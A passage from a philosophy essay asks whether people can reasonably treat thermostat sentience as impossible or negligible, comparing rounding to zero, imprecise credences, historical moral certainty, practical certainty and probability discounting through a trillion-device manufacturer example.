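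A person can avoid these problems by keeping the original number and returning to it when evidence arrives. But if they use the original number whenever they learn something, it is hard to see why we should say their credence is really 0, since they have rounded only the number they report.

### A range instead of a number

If people have no definite tiny credence, it might be more honest to say so than to round it to zero. Some philosophers think that a person's opinion can be imprecise, so that a range of numbers represents it better than any single number. For example, a person might give their credence in thermostat sentience as the range from 0 to 10^-6, without favouring any number in it.

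This is different from the ranges in the survey research, which Manski and Molinari used because they didn't know which number a person had in mind. Here the person doesn't have a number in mind. *Capturing richer information*, a paper on surveys that accept ranges as answers, argues that a single number can be the wrong answer when the question is ambiguous or the person lacks knowledge. Both probably apply to thermostat sentience. For beings that are better candidates for consciousness, Sebo suggests that researchers could start with a range such as 10% to 90% and revise it as evidence comes in. His aim is to avoid extreme starting points, so a range that begins at zero doesn't quite fit his purpose.

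If the person has a range of credences, the expected weight of the trillion devices ranges from 0 to 1,000 humans. The person therefore can't tell from the range whether the devices matter a great deal or not at all.

Evidence may not narrow a range of credences that includes 0. The usual way to update a range is to conditionalize every number in it. Evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if thermostats are sentient raises the upper end from 10^-6 to about 1%, but the lower end stays at 0. A second piece of equally strong evidence raises the upper end to about 99% and still leaves the lower end at 0. The evidence has taken the person from a fairly definite opinion, that thermostat sentience is extremely unlikely, to almost no opinion.

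Excluding zero from the range does not solve this. A range containing every number above 0 up to 10^-6 satisfies regularity, but it still contains numbers arbitrarily close to 0. After any finite amount of evidence, some of these will have hardly moved.

The person needs a further rule to make a decision. Suppose a manufacturer could protect all trillion devices from possible suffering, but doing so would sacrifice welfare equal to that of 100 humans. Under a rule that uses the lower end of the range, the manufacturer should not protect the devices, since they count for nothing. Under a cautious rule, which compares the worst expected result of each option, the manufacturer should protect them, because not doing so could mean an expected loss equal to the welfare of 1,000 humans. A permissive rule allows any choice that would be best on at least one number in the range, so the manufacturer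 may do either. A person could also use the midpoint, as Friedman and colleagues did when they turned vague phrases into numbers. The midpoint is 5 × 10^-7, which gives the devices a weight of 500 humans, but acting on it amounts to having a precise credence, which the person said they lacked.

Of these rules, only the one that uses the lower end of the range always leads to ignoring the thermostats, even after the second experiment, when the range runs from 0 to 99%. Hardly anyone would defend ignoring a trillion devices at that point. A person who ignores the thermostats under the permissive rule has to accept that somebody with the same opinion could reasonably spend a fortune on them.

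A range that starts above zero works better because it lets the person learn from evidence. If their credence runs from 10^-12 to 10^-6, the expected weight of the devices runs from a thousandth of a human to 1,000 humans. After the first experiment, the lower end of the credence range rises to 10^-8, and the expected weight is at least ten humans. But the person has to explain why the range starts at 10^-12 and not at 10^-9 or 10^-20, and they adopted a range because they couldn't tell numbers like these apart.

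## Treating the matter as settled for practical purposes

A person who can't justify a credence of zero in thermostat sentience could keep a credence of one in a million and ignore the possibility when making decisions. When buying a thermostat, they would compare prices without considering whether it might suffer, though if pressed they would admit that they aren't absolutely certain it can't. This practical certainty respects regularity because the person keeps a nonzero credence, which evidence can still raise.

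### Moral certainty

Centuries ago, writers called a claim "morally certain" if it was certain enough to live by, even though nobody could prove it. Jakob Bernoulli quantified this idea in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). He called something morally certain if its probability was so close to full certainty that nobody could notice the difference, and gave 999 chances in 1,000 as an example. He added that full certainty is so rare that necessity and custom make people treat the morally certain as absolutely certain. He wanted magistrates to fix the limit, perhaps at 99 in 100 or 999 in 1,000, so that judges would all apply the same standard.

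Bernoulli's definition concerns how certain a claim is, but his remark about custom is a rule for action, and his advice to magistrates is a policy for courts. He accepted that some doubt remained. He calculated how many pebbles a person must draw from an urn to be morally certain that the proportion of white ones in the sample is close to the true proportion. Odds of 1,000 to 1 required 25,550 draws, and he gave a larger number for readers who wanted odds of 10,000 to 1.

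The French naturalist Buffon proposed a much stricter limit in 1777. According to the mortality tables he used, a man of 56 has about one chance in 10,000 of dying within the next day, yet a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about it. Buffon concluded that people should treat any chance that small as zero. Daniel Bernoulli, Jakob's nephew, objected that the tables include men who are ill and have good reason to worry, and suggested one in 100,000 instead.

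Buffon's evidence was about what people fear, but he used his conclusion to decide how much a gamble is worth. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one coin for heads on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play. If we ignore every outcome with a chance below one in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth six and a half coins. This use of Buffon's limit is a form of probability discounting.

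The twentieth-century French mathematician Émile Borel set several limits below which a probability can be neglected, each for a different scale. A Parisian of his day had about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a traffic accident on any given day, and Borel thought that anyone who stayed indoors to avoid this risk would seem mad. He therefore called 10^-6 negligible on the human scale. For matters that affect everyone on Earth, he divided this by roughly the number of people, a billion or so, to get 10^-15. His limit on the cosmic scale was around 10^-50. He also stated what he called the single law of chance, which makes a claim about the world, that events with a sufficiently small probability never happen, or at least gives a rule for action, that we must act as if they were impossible.

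A person with a credence of 10^-6 in thermostat sentience is morally certain, by Bernoulli's standard or Buffon's, that thermostats feel nothing. That credence is at Borel's limit for private life, but it is a billion times his limit for matters that affect everyone. Borel saw that a chance one person can sensibly ignore may not be negligible when it applies to a great many beings. If we use his method for a trillion devices and divide the human limit by their number, we get 10^-18. Even if each device counts for only a thousandth of a person, the limit is 10^-15.

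### One credence for evidence and another for decisions

Modern philosophers have tried to explain how somebody can treat a claim as certain without being certain of it. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Outright Belief* (2012), proposes that people have two sets of credences. Theoretical credences reflect how well the evidence supports each claim, while people use practical credences to make decisions. On this view, to believe something outright is to have a stable disposition to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal practical purposes.

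Wedgwood thinks that nobody with a finite mind could make decisions without treating some uncertain matters as settled. When choosing between the bus and the train from London to Oxford, he might consider only whether the traffic will be light, in which case the bus takes about an hour and a half, or heavy, in which case it takes at least two hours. His evidence doesn't rule out that the bus will crash or that terrorists will hijack it. But a traveller who tried to consider every such possibility would never finish, so Wedgwood reasons as if it were certain that one of the two traffic conditions will hold.

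People also need theoretical credences, because they have to know when to stop treating something as certain. For nearly every purpose, Wedgwood treats it as certain that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. But he would refuse a bet that paid him $1 if it is and had him tortured to death if it isn't, and for that decision his practical credence would fall below 1. This also explains why a person who says without hesitation that thermostats feel nothing would refuse Williamson's penny for agreeing to be tortured if they do. On Wedgwood's account, this person is consistent, because the offer gives them a reason to stop treating the matter as settled.

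Practical credences should aim at the truth, not at convenience. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent in court while being almost sure that the client is guilty. Wedgwood, following Michael Bratman, calls this acceptance and distinguishes it from belief. A manufacturer who treated thermostats as insentient only because it was cheaper would also be accepting that they are insentient, and could do the same with a creature that was probably in pain. The stakes matter to practical credences only because they affect how important it is to believe the claim if it is true compared with not believing it if it is false.

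Wedgwood suggests measuring how bad a practical credence is by its distance from the truth, raised to some power n that depends on the situation. Let p be a person's theoretical credence in thermostat sentience and q their practical credence. The expected badness of q is

p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)q^n,

and the value of q that makes this smallest satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1)).

When n is 2, the theoretical and practical credences are the same. Wedgwood thinks that most practical situations call for a lower power, and he gives 1.1 as an example. A theoretical credence of 10^-6 then produces a practical credence of about 10^-60, at which a trillion devices have an expected weight of 10^-51 humans. Because this credence isn't exactly zero, the measures he uses as examples never give a practical credence of exactly 1 that thermostats feel nothing (though other measures could), but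 the difference is too small to notice.

He also allows that some situations might call for a higher power. If n is 3, the practical credence rises to about one in a thousand, and the same devices count for as much as a million humans. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which measure suits a decision about a trillion devices, and Wedgwood gives no rule for choosing the measure based on the stakes. It would be odd, though, to use the most dismissive measure when so much might be at stake.

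### Belief as a habit of reasoning

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe something simpler than a second set of credences. They think that believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, which high stakes can override. In their example, Hannah has made three sandwiches, one almond butter, one peanut butter and one tuna, and told Sarah that the almond butter is on the right. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right. When the visitor is her nephew, who would die if he ate peanuts, she has the same evidence about the sandwiches but gives him the tuna, because she can't tell almond butter from peanut butter by looking.

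Treating a claim as true differs from acting as though it were true. Another of their characters, Renzo, is choosing between two trains to return a rented DVD before the shop closes. One costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. The expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the first. He could also allow for a one-in-10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another, which makes the expected costs $3.0003 and $4.5002. He would take the same train after more arithmetic. He acts as if his ticket will work on both calculations, but he treats this as true only on the shorter one.

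Most people treat it as true that thermostats feel nothing, so they never weigh the possibility of sentience in their decisions. A very scrupulous person might include a one-in-a-million chance of sentience in every decision about heating, but would almost always make the same choice as everyone else and spend much more time on it. Someone who treats the matter as settled for practical purposes can have the same theoretical credence without doing the calculation.

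This account also explains how a person who says that thermostats feel nothing can be right or wrong. Ross and Schroeder point out that someone who merely gives a claim a high probability hasn't taken a stand on it. If the claim turns out to be false, they can fairly reply that they had allowed for that. Someone who treats it as settled that thermostats feel nothing has taken a stand, and they are wrong if thermostats feel something. Wimmer (2021) disputes whether believing a claim requires a disposition to reason from it, but practical certainty requires only the disposition, whether or not belief always accompanies it.

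Roger Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that to believe something is to have credence 1 in it, but that a person's credences depend partly on which possibilities they take seriously in a given context. Someone choosing a thermostat in a shop doesn't take its sentience seriously, so their credence in it is 0. At a philosophy seminar an hour later, their credence might be 10^-6, although they have no new evidence. Full belief in Levi's sense also involves a credence of 0, but a person needs a good reason to give it up, whereas on Clarke's account a change of subject may be enough.

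Clarke's view is the only one of these on which practical certainty might break regularity. The shopper has credence zero in something they would call possible if asked. This is allowed, at least while they are in the shop, if regularity forbids credence zero only in what a person hasn't ruled out, but not if it forbids credence zero in anything that could be true. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's proposal, treating it as an attempt to avoid the unwelcome result that people have almost no beliefs if belief requires certainty. In a later exchange, *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (2024), Clarke and Julia Staffel discuss whether belief is a special case of credence, and Staffel argues that we need to distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. If the shopper's zero belongs only to a model of how they are reasoning, they need not have ruled anything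 out.

### How much ignoring a possibility can cost

Reasoning as if a claim were certain saves effort. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. They think there is a 48% chance that it is in New York, 48% Boston and 4% Los Angeles. The chances of rain in the three cities are 70%, 90% and 10%. The full calculation gives a 77.2% chance of rain. If they ignore Los Angeles, they can just average 70% and 90% to get 80%.

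Ignoring a possibility with probability p changes the probability of anything else by at most p. So ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that thermostats are sentient changes the probability of rain, or of a rise in the price of copper, by at most one in a million.

The error in an expected value has no such limit, because it also depends on how much is at stake in the ignored possibility. The tennis example makes ignoring small chances seem safe because it involves estimating only a probability.

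Clarke and, before him, the economist John Harsanyi suggested that people reason in each context as if they had just learned that the possibilities they are ignoring are false, and adjust all their other credences to fit. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization. The arithmetic is the same as when someone rounds a credence to zero, but here the person keeps the original credence and can go back to it, though knowing when to do so takes effort. Staffel thinks pseudo-conditionalization is far too demanding to be how people simplify their reasoning, and that the simpler methods they could use can leave their attitudes inconsistent. In *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, Kinney notes that pseudo-conditionalization is as hard to compute as ordinary conditionalization, and responds to Staffel with an alternative.

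A thermostat manufacturer might show this inconsistency by approving a design for a trillion devices without considering sentience, then agreeing at an ethics meeting the same day to spend money on preventing even very unlikely forms of mass suffering. Each decision would make sense under some set of credences, but together they waste money, because the manufacturer is paying to prevent a harm that a slightly different design might have avoided for free.

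### The hypothesis for theory and the hypothesis for practice

Sebo makes a related distinction for consciousness research in *Everything and nothing is conscious*. A scientist's actual hypothesis is the one that current evidence and arguments support best, while a working hypothesis is the one most likely to help science make progress. He thinks these can reasonably differ. A researcher who doubts that plants are conscious might assume that they are in order to come up with new experiments, or that they aren't in order to make experiments simpler to run. Sebo cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that, in one standard method of statistical testing, "accepting" a hypothesis originally meant acting as if it were true.

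He draws a similar distinction in ethics. An ideal hypothesis about which beings are conscious strikes the best balance between the errors of treating objects as subjects and treating subjects as objects. A non-ideal hypothesis is the one that will lead to the most moral progress, given what people can understand and are willing to do. He expects the non-ideal hypothesis to leave out more beings in many cases, because people adopt small changes more readily than big ones.

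An engineer could use Sebo's distinction between actual and working hypotheses to defend practical certainty about thermostats. The engineer would have a credence of 10^-6 in thermostat sentience but would work on the assumption that thermostats feel nothing. This seems harmless in engineering, where nobody expects to discover anything new about heating by supposing that thermostats are in pain.

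It is less clear that the distinction supports ignoring thermostats in ethics. Sebo's reason for adopting a more exclusive assumption in practice is that people won't yet accept a more inclusive one. That reason doesn't depend on how likely the excluded beings are to be conscious. It could also justify a campaigner in saying nothing about insects to an audience that has only just accepted that fish feel pain. The campaigner would be accepting the more exclusive assumption, in Bratman's sense, even if nearly sure that insects feel pain too. Sebo also wants such assumptions to make it possible to include more beings later, so he would not regard the question as closed.

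He warns that people may come to believe what they have only assumed. If someone works for years on the hypothesis that all living things are conscious, others may start to find it more plausible than the evidence warrants. Conversely, an engineer who has treated thermostats as insentient for 30 years may feel much surer of it than at the start, without having learned anything relevant.

### A trillion devices raise the stakes

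All of these philosophers agree that we should not rely on practical certainty when a mistake would be serious enough. Relying on it seems to work well for a single thermostat. On the earlier figures, one device has an expected weight of a billionth of a human, which over a year corresponds to about 0.03 seconds of one person's life. A householder who thought about the question for a minute would use roughly 2,000 times as much time as was at stake.

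A manufacturer deciding about a trillion devices has 1,000 humans at stake in expectation. Suppose, as before, that protecting all the devices from possible suffering would sacrifice as much welfare as 100 humans have. If the protection would work, the manufacturer's decision looks more like Sarah's decision about her nephew than her decision about her friend. So practical certainty allows people to ignore a few thermostats, which hardly anyone was worried about, but it seems to fail for very large numbers of them, which is the case people wanted it for.

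Ross and Schroeder discuss a principle that makes this worse for anyone who hoped to rely on knowledge instead. It says that a person doesn't know something if they face a choice in which it would be irrational to act as if it were true. On this principle, Sarah knows which sandwich is the almond one when she serves her friend, but not when she serves her nephew. Similarly, a householder could know that thermostats feel nothing while a manufacturer with the same evidence didn't. A dogmatist will reply that the manufacturer also has credence zero, so ignoring the devices is rational and the principle doesn't apply. But that reply assumes that the manufacturer has the knowledge in question.

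Some philosophers deny that the stakes affect what a person is entitled to believe in this way. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, keep a version of the idea that practical factors can shift a threshold for belief. On a permissive view, the same evidence might allow one person to believe that thermostats feel nothing and another to suspend judgment. The number of devices could then be a reason to suspend judgment without making belief a mistake about the evidence. The manufacturer would still have to decide what to do about the one-in-a-million chance.

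It is also unclear how a manufacturer would notice the stakes. Sarah knows that her nephew has an allergy whatever she believes about the sandwiches, and this prompts her to be careful. The stakes for thermostats are high only if they are sentient, which the manufacturer treats as false. A manufacturer who never considers the possibility will see no special reason for care in making a trillion thermostats. Ross and Schroeder say that the disposition to treat a claim as true can give way when the consequences of a mistake are particularly salient, but here they may never become salient unless someone else raises the possibility of sentience.

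This might explain why people remain practically certain about thermostats, but it doesn't justify their certainty. On Wedgwood's account, the manufacturer still has a theoretical credence of 10^-6 and knows how many devices there are, so it can work out what is at stake. Since it has checked everything else about the design, not having done this calculation is a poor excuse for treating the matter as settled.

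### Reasons to leave the question closed

A defender of practical certainty can answer that the stakes are high only if somebody can do something about them. Sarah can offer a safe sandwich, but the manufacturer has no equivalent because nobody knows what would be good or bad for a thermostat. Making the thermostat switch the heating on less often would help if switching hurts it, but would make things worse if it enjoys switching.

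Suppose that making every device switch less often would either spare or deprive the devices of welfare worth 1,000 humans in expectation, depending on whether they dislike or enjoy switching. Let r be the probability that they dislike it if they are sentient. The expected benefit of the change is

r × 1,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = (2r − 1) × 1,000 humans.

When r is 50%, the benefit is zero, and the manufacturer loses nothing by ignoring the question. At 51%, the benefit is 20 humans, which is still less than the loss of 100. The change is worth making only if r is above 55%.

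This is a good reply to the example as it stands, since a thermostat's behaviour gives no reason to think that it dislikes switching rather than enjoying it. The reply also works against proposals to make fewer thermostats, because nobody knows whether their lives would be worth living. But it gives people a reason to leave thermostats as they are, not a reason to treat them as insentient, since it would work equally well if everyone were certain that thermostats were sentient. The reply could also fail, because a theory of consciousness that implied thermostats feel something might also imply what they feel. If the theory raised r to 60%, the benefit would be 200 humans even if the credence in sentience stayed the same, and the change would be worth making.

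Someone could study the question instead of changing the design. With 1,000 humans at stake, a fairly cheap study would be worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of showing what is good for thermostats. It is currently hard to say what such a study would measure, so a manufacturer could reasonably fund general consciousness research instead, which would also help with insects and other more likely candidates for sentience.

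Deliberating takes time and effort, which is another reason to leave the question closed. Ross and Schroeder argue that people can't always reason about whether to ignore a possibility before they ignore it, because this reasoning would involve an endless series of further possibilities. A company that looked into every one-in-a-million hypothesis about its products would never sell anything. There are countless such hypotheses, and some would be reasons for opposite actions. For example, taking a thermostat apart might cause it to suffer, or it might end its suffering.

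That justifies a habit of ignoring such hypotheses, but not keeping to it after somebody has done the thinking. The 0.03 seconds at stake for one householder becomes 1,000 years of human life, every year, across all trillion devices. One competent committee could look into the matter for everybody in a tiny fraction of that time. If all householders rightly leave the question alone and no manufacturer or regulator takes it up, a possible harm worth investigating will go uninvestigated, because no individual is responsible for enough thermostats to justify the effort.

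Practical certainty may also be hard to recover once someone has lost it. According to Staffel, people can choose to accept a claim, but the cognitive processes that produce outright beliefs are mostly automatic. A person can stop relying on a belief by thinking about how it might be wrong, but they can't start again just by deciding to. Someone who has read about the trillion devices may think of the question whenever they see a thermostat. They can still adopt a policy of ignoring it, but unlike ordinary shoppers, they will need a reason for doing so.

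### Practical certainty and discounting

A policy of ignoring the question because the chance is so small looks very much like probability discounting. A shopper who discounts small chances and one who is practically certain that a thermostat isn't sentient would both have a credence of 10^-6 in its sentience, and both would buy it. If enough depended on that chance, the discounter would still ignore it because it is small, but the practically certain shopper would consider it, having ignored it only because considering it wasn't worth the trouble.

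In the table, the original credence is 10^-6, and the discounter ignores chances below one in 10,000. The new evidence is 10,000 times more likely if thermostats are sentient. The last column covers whether to protect a trillion devices by sacrificing the welfare of 100 humans, assuming the protection would work. "Rounding" means setting the credence itself to zero.

| Approach | Credence held | Response to new evidence | Effect of more devices | Choice in the example |
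|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatism | 0 | Stays at 0 unless the evidence destroys the claim to know | None | Don't protect |
| Rounding | 0 | Stays at 0 unless the person goes back to the old number | None | Don't protect |
| Practical certainty | 10^-6 | Rises to about 1% | Makes the person reopen the question | Protect |
| Discounting | 10^-6 | Rises to about 1%, which is above the threshold | None while the credence is below the threshold | Don't protect |

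Of the two approaches that keep a positive credence, only discounting can lead the manufacturer to leave the devices unprotected, and whether it does depends on the threshold. Sebo, citing Monton, reports thresholds ranging from Buffon's one in 10,000 down to one in ten quadrillion, which is close to Borel's limit for the whole Earth. A discounter who chose the lowest threshold would protect the devices.

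Philosophers disagree about whether discounting very small probabilities is rational. In 2014, Nicholas Smith argued that for any decision there is some probability so small that a rational person need not consider outcomes below it. He argued this partly on the grounds that no practical rule requires infinite precision, just as no engineer needs a part to be exactly the right length. Yoaav Isaacs replied in 2016 that Smith's proposal either violates other principles that are very hard to give up or permits people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith doubted that his view had this result, and answered that the result would be acceptable if it did.

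Ignored risks can add up, as they did for the factory's parts. The risks from thermostats of a single design don't add up this way, so a discounter who ignores more of them doesn't make a disaster more likely, although they may make an unlikely disaster very large.

Smith's position is closer to practical certainty than Buffon's because he lets the threshold for a negligible probability vary between decisions. Someone who lowers the threshold whenever more is at stake will reopen the same questions as someone who is practically certain. If they keep it fixed, they will sometimes ignore a chance that they know is important by their own calculations, which a practically certain person wouldn't do.

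Some people might want to be practically certain that thermostats are not sentient, whatever the stakes, while still taking other one-in-a-million chances seriously. Buffon and Smith offer general reasons for ignoring small chances, but anyone who ignores only this one needs a reason specific to thermostats. If the reason is that the hypothesis is too silly to count, they probably think its probability is well below one in a million, and should lower their credence instead.
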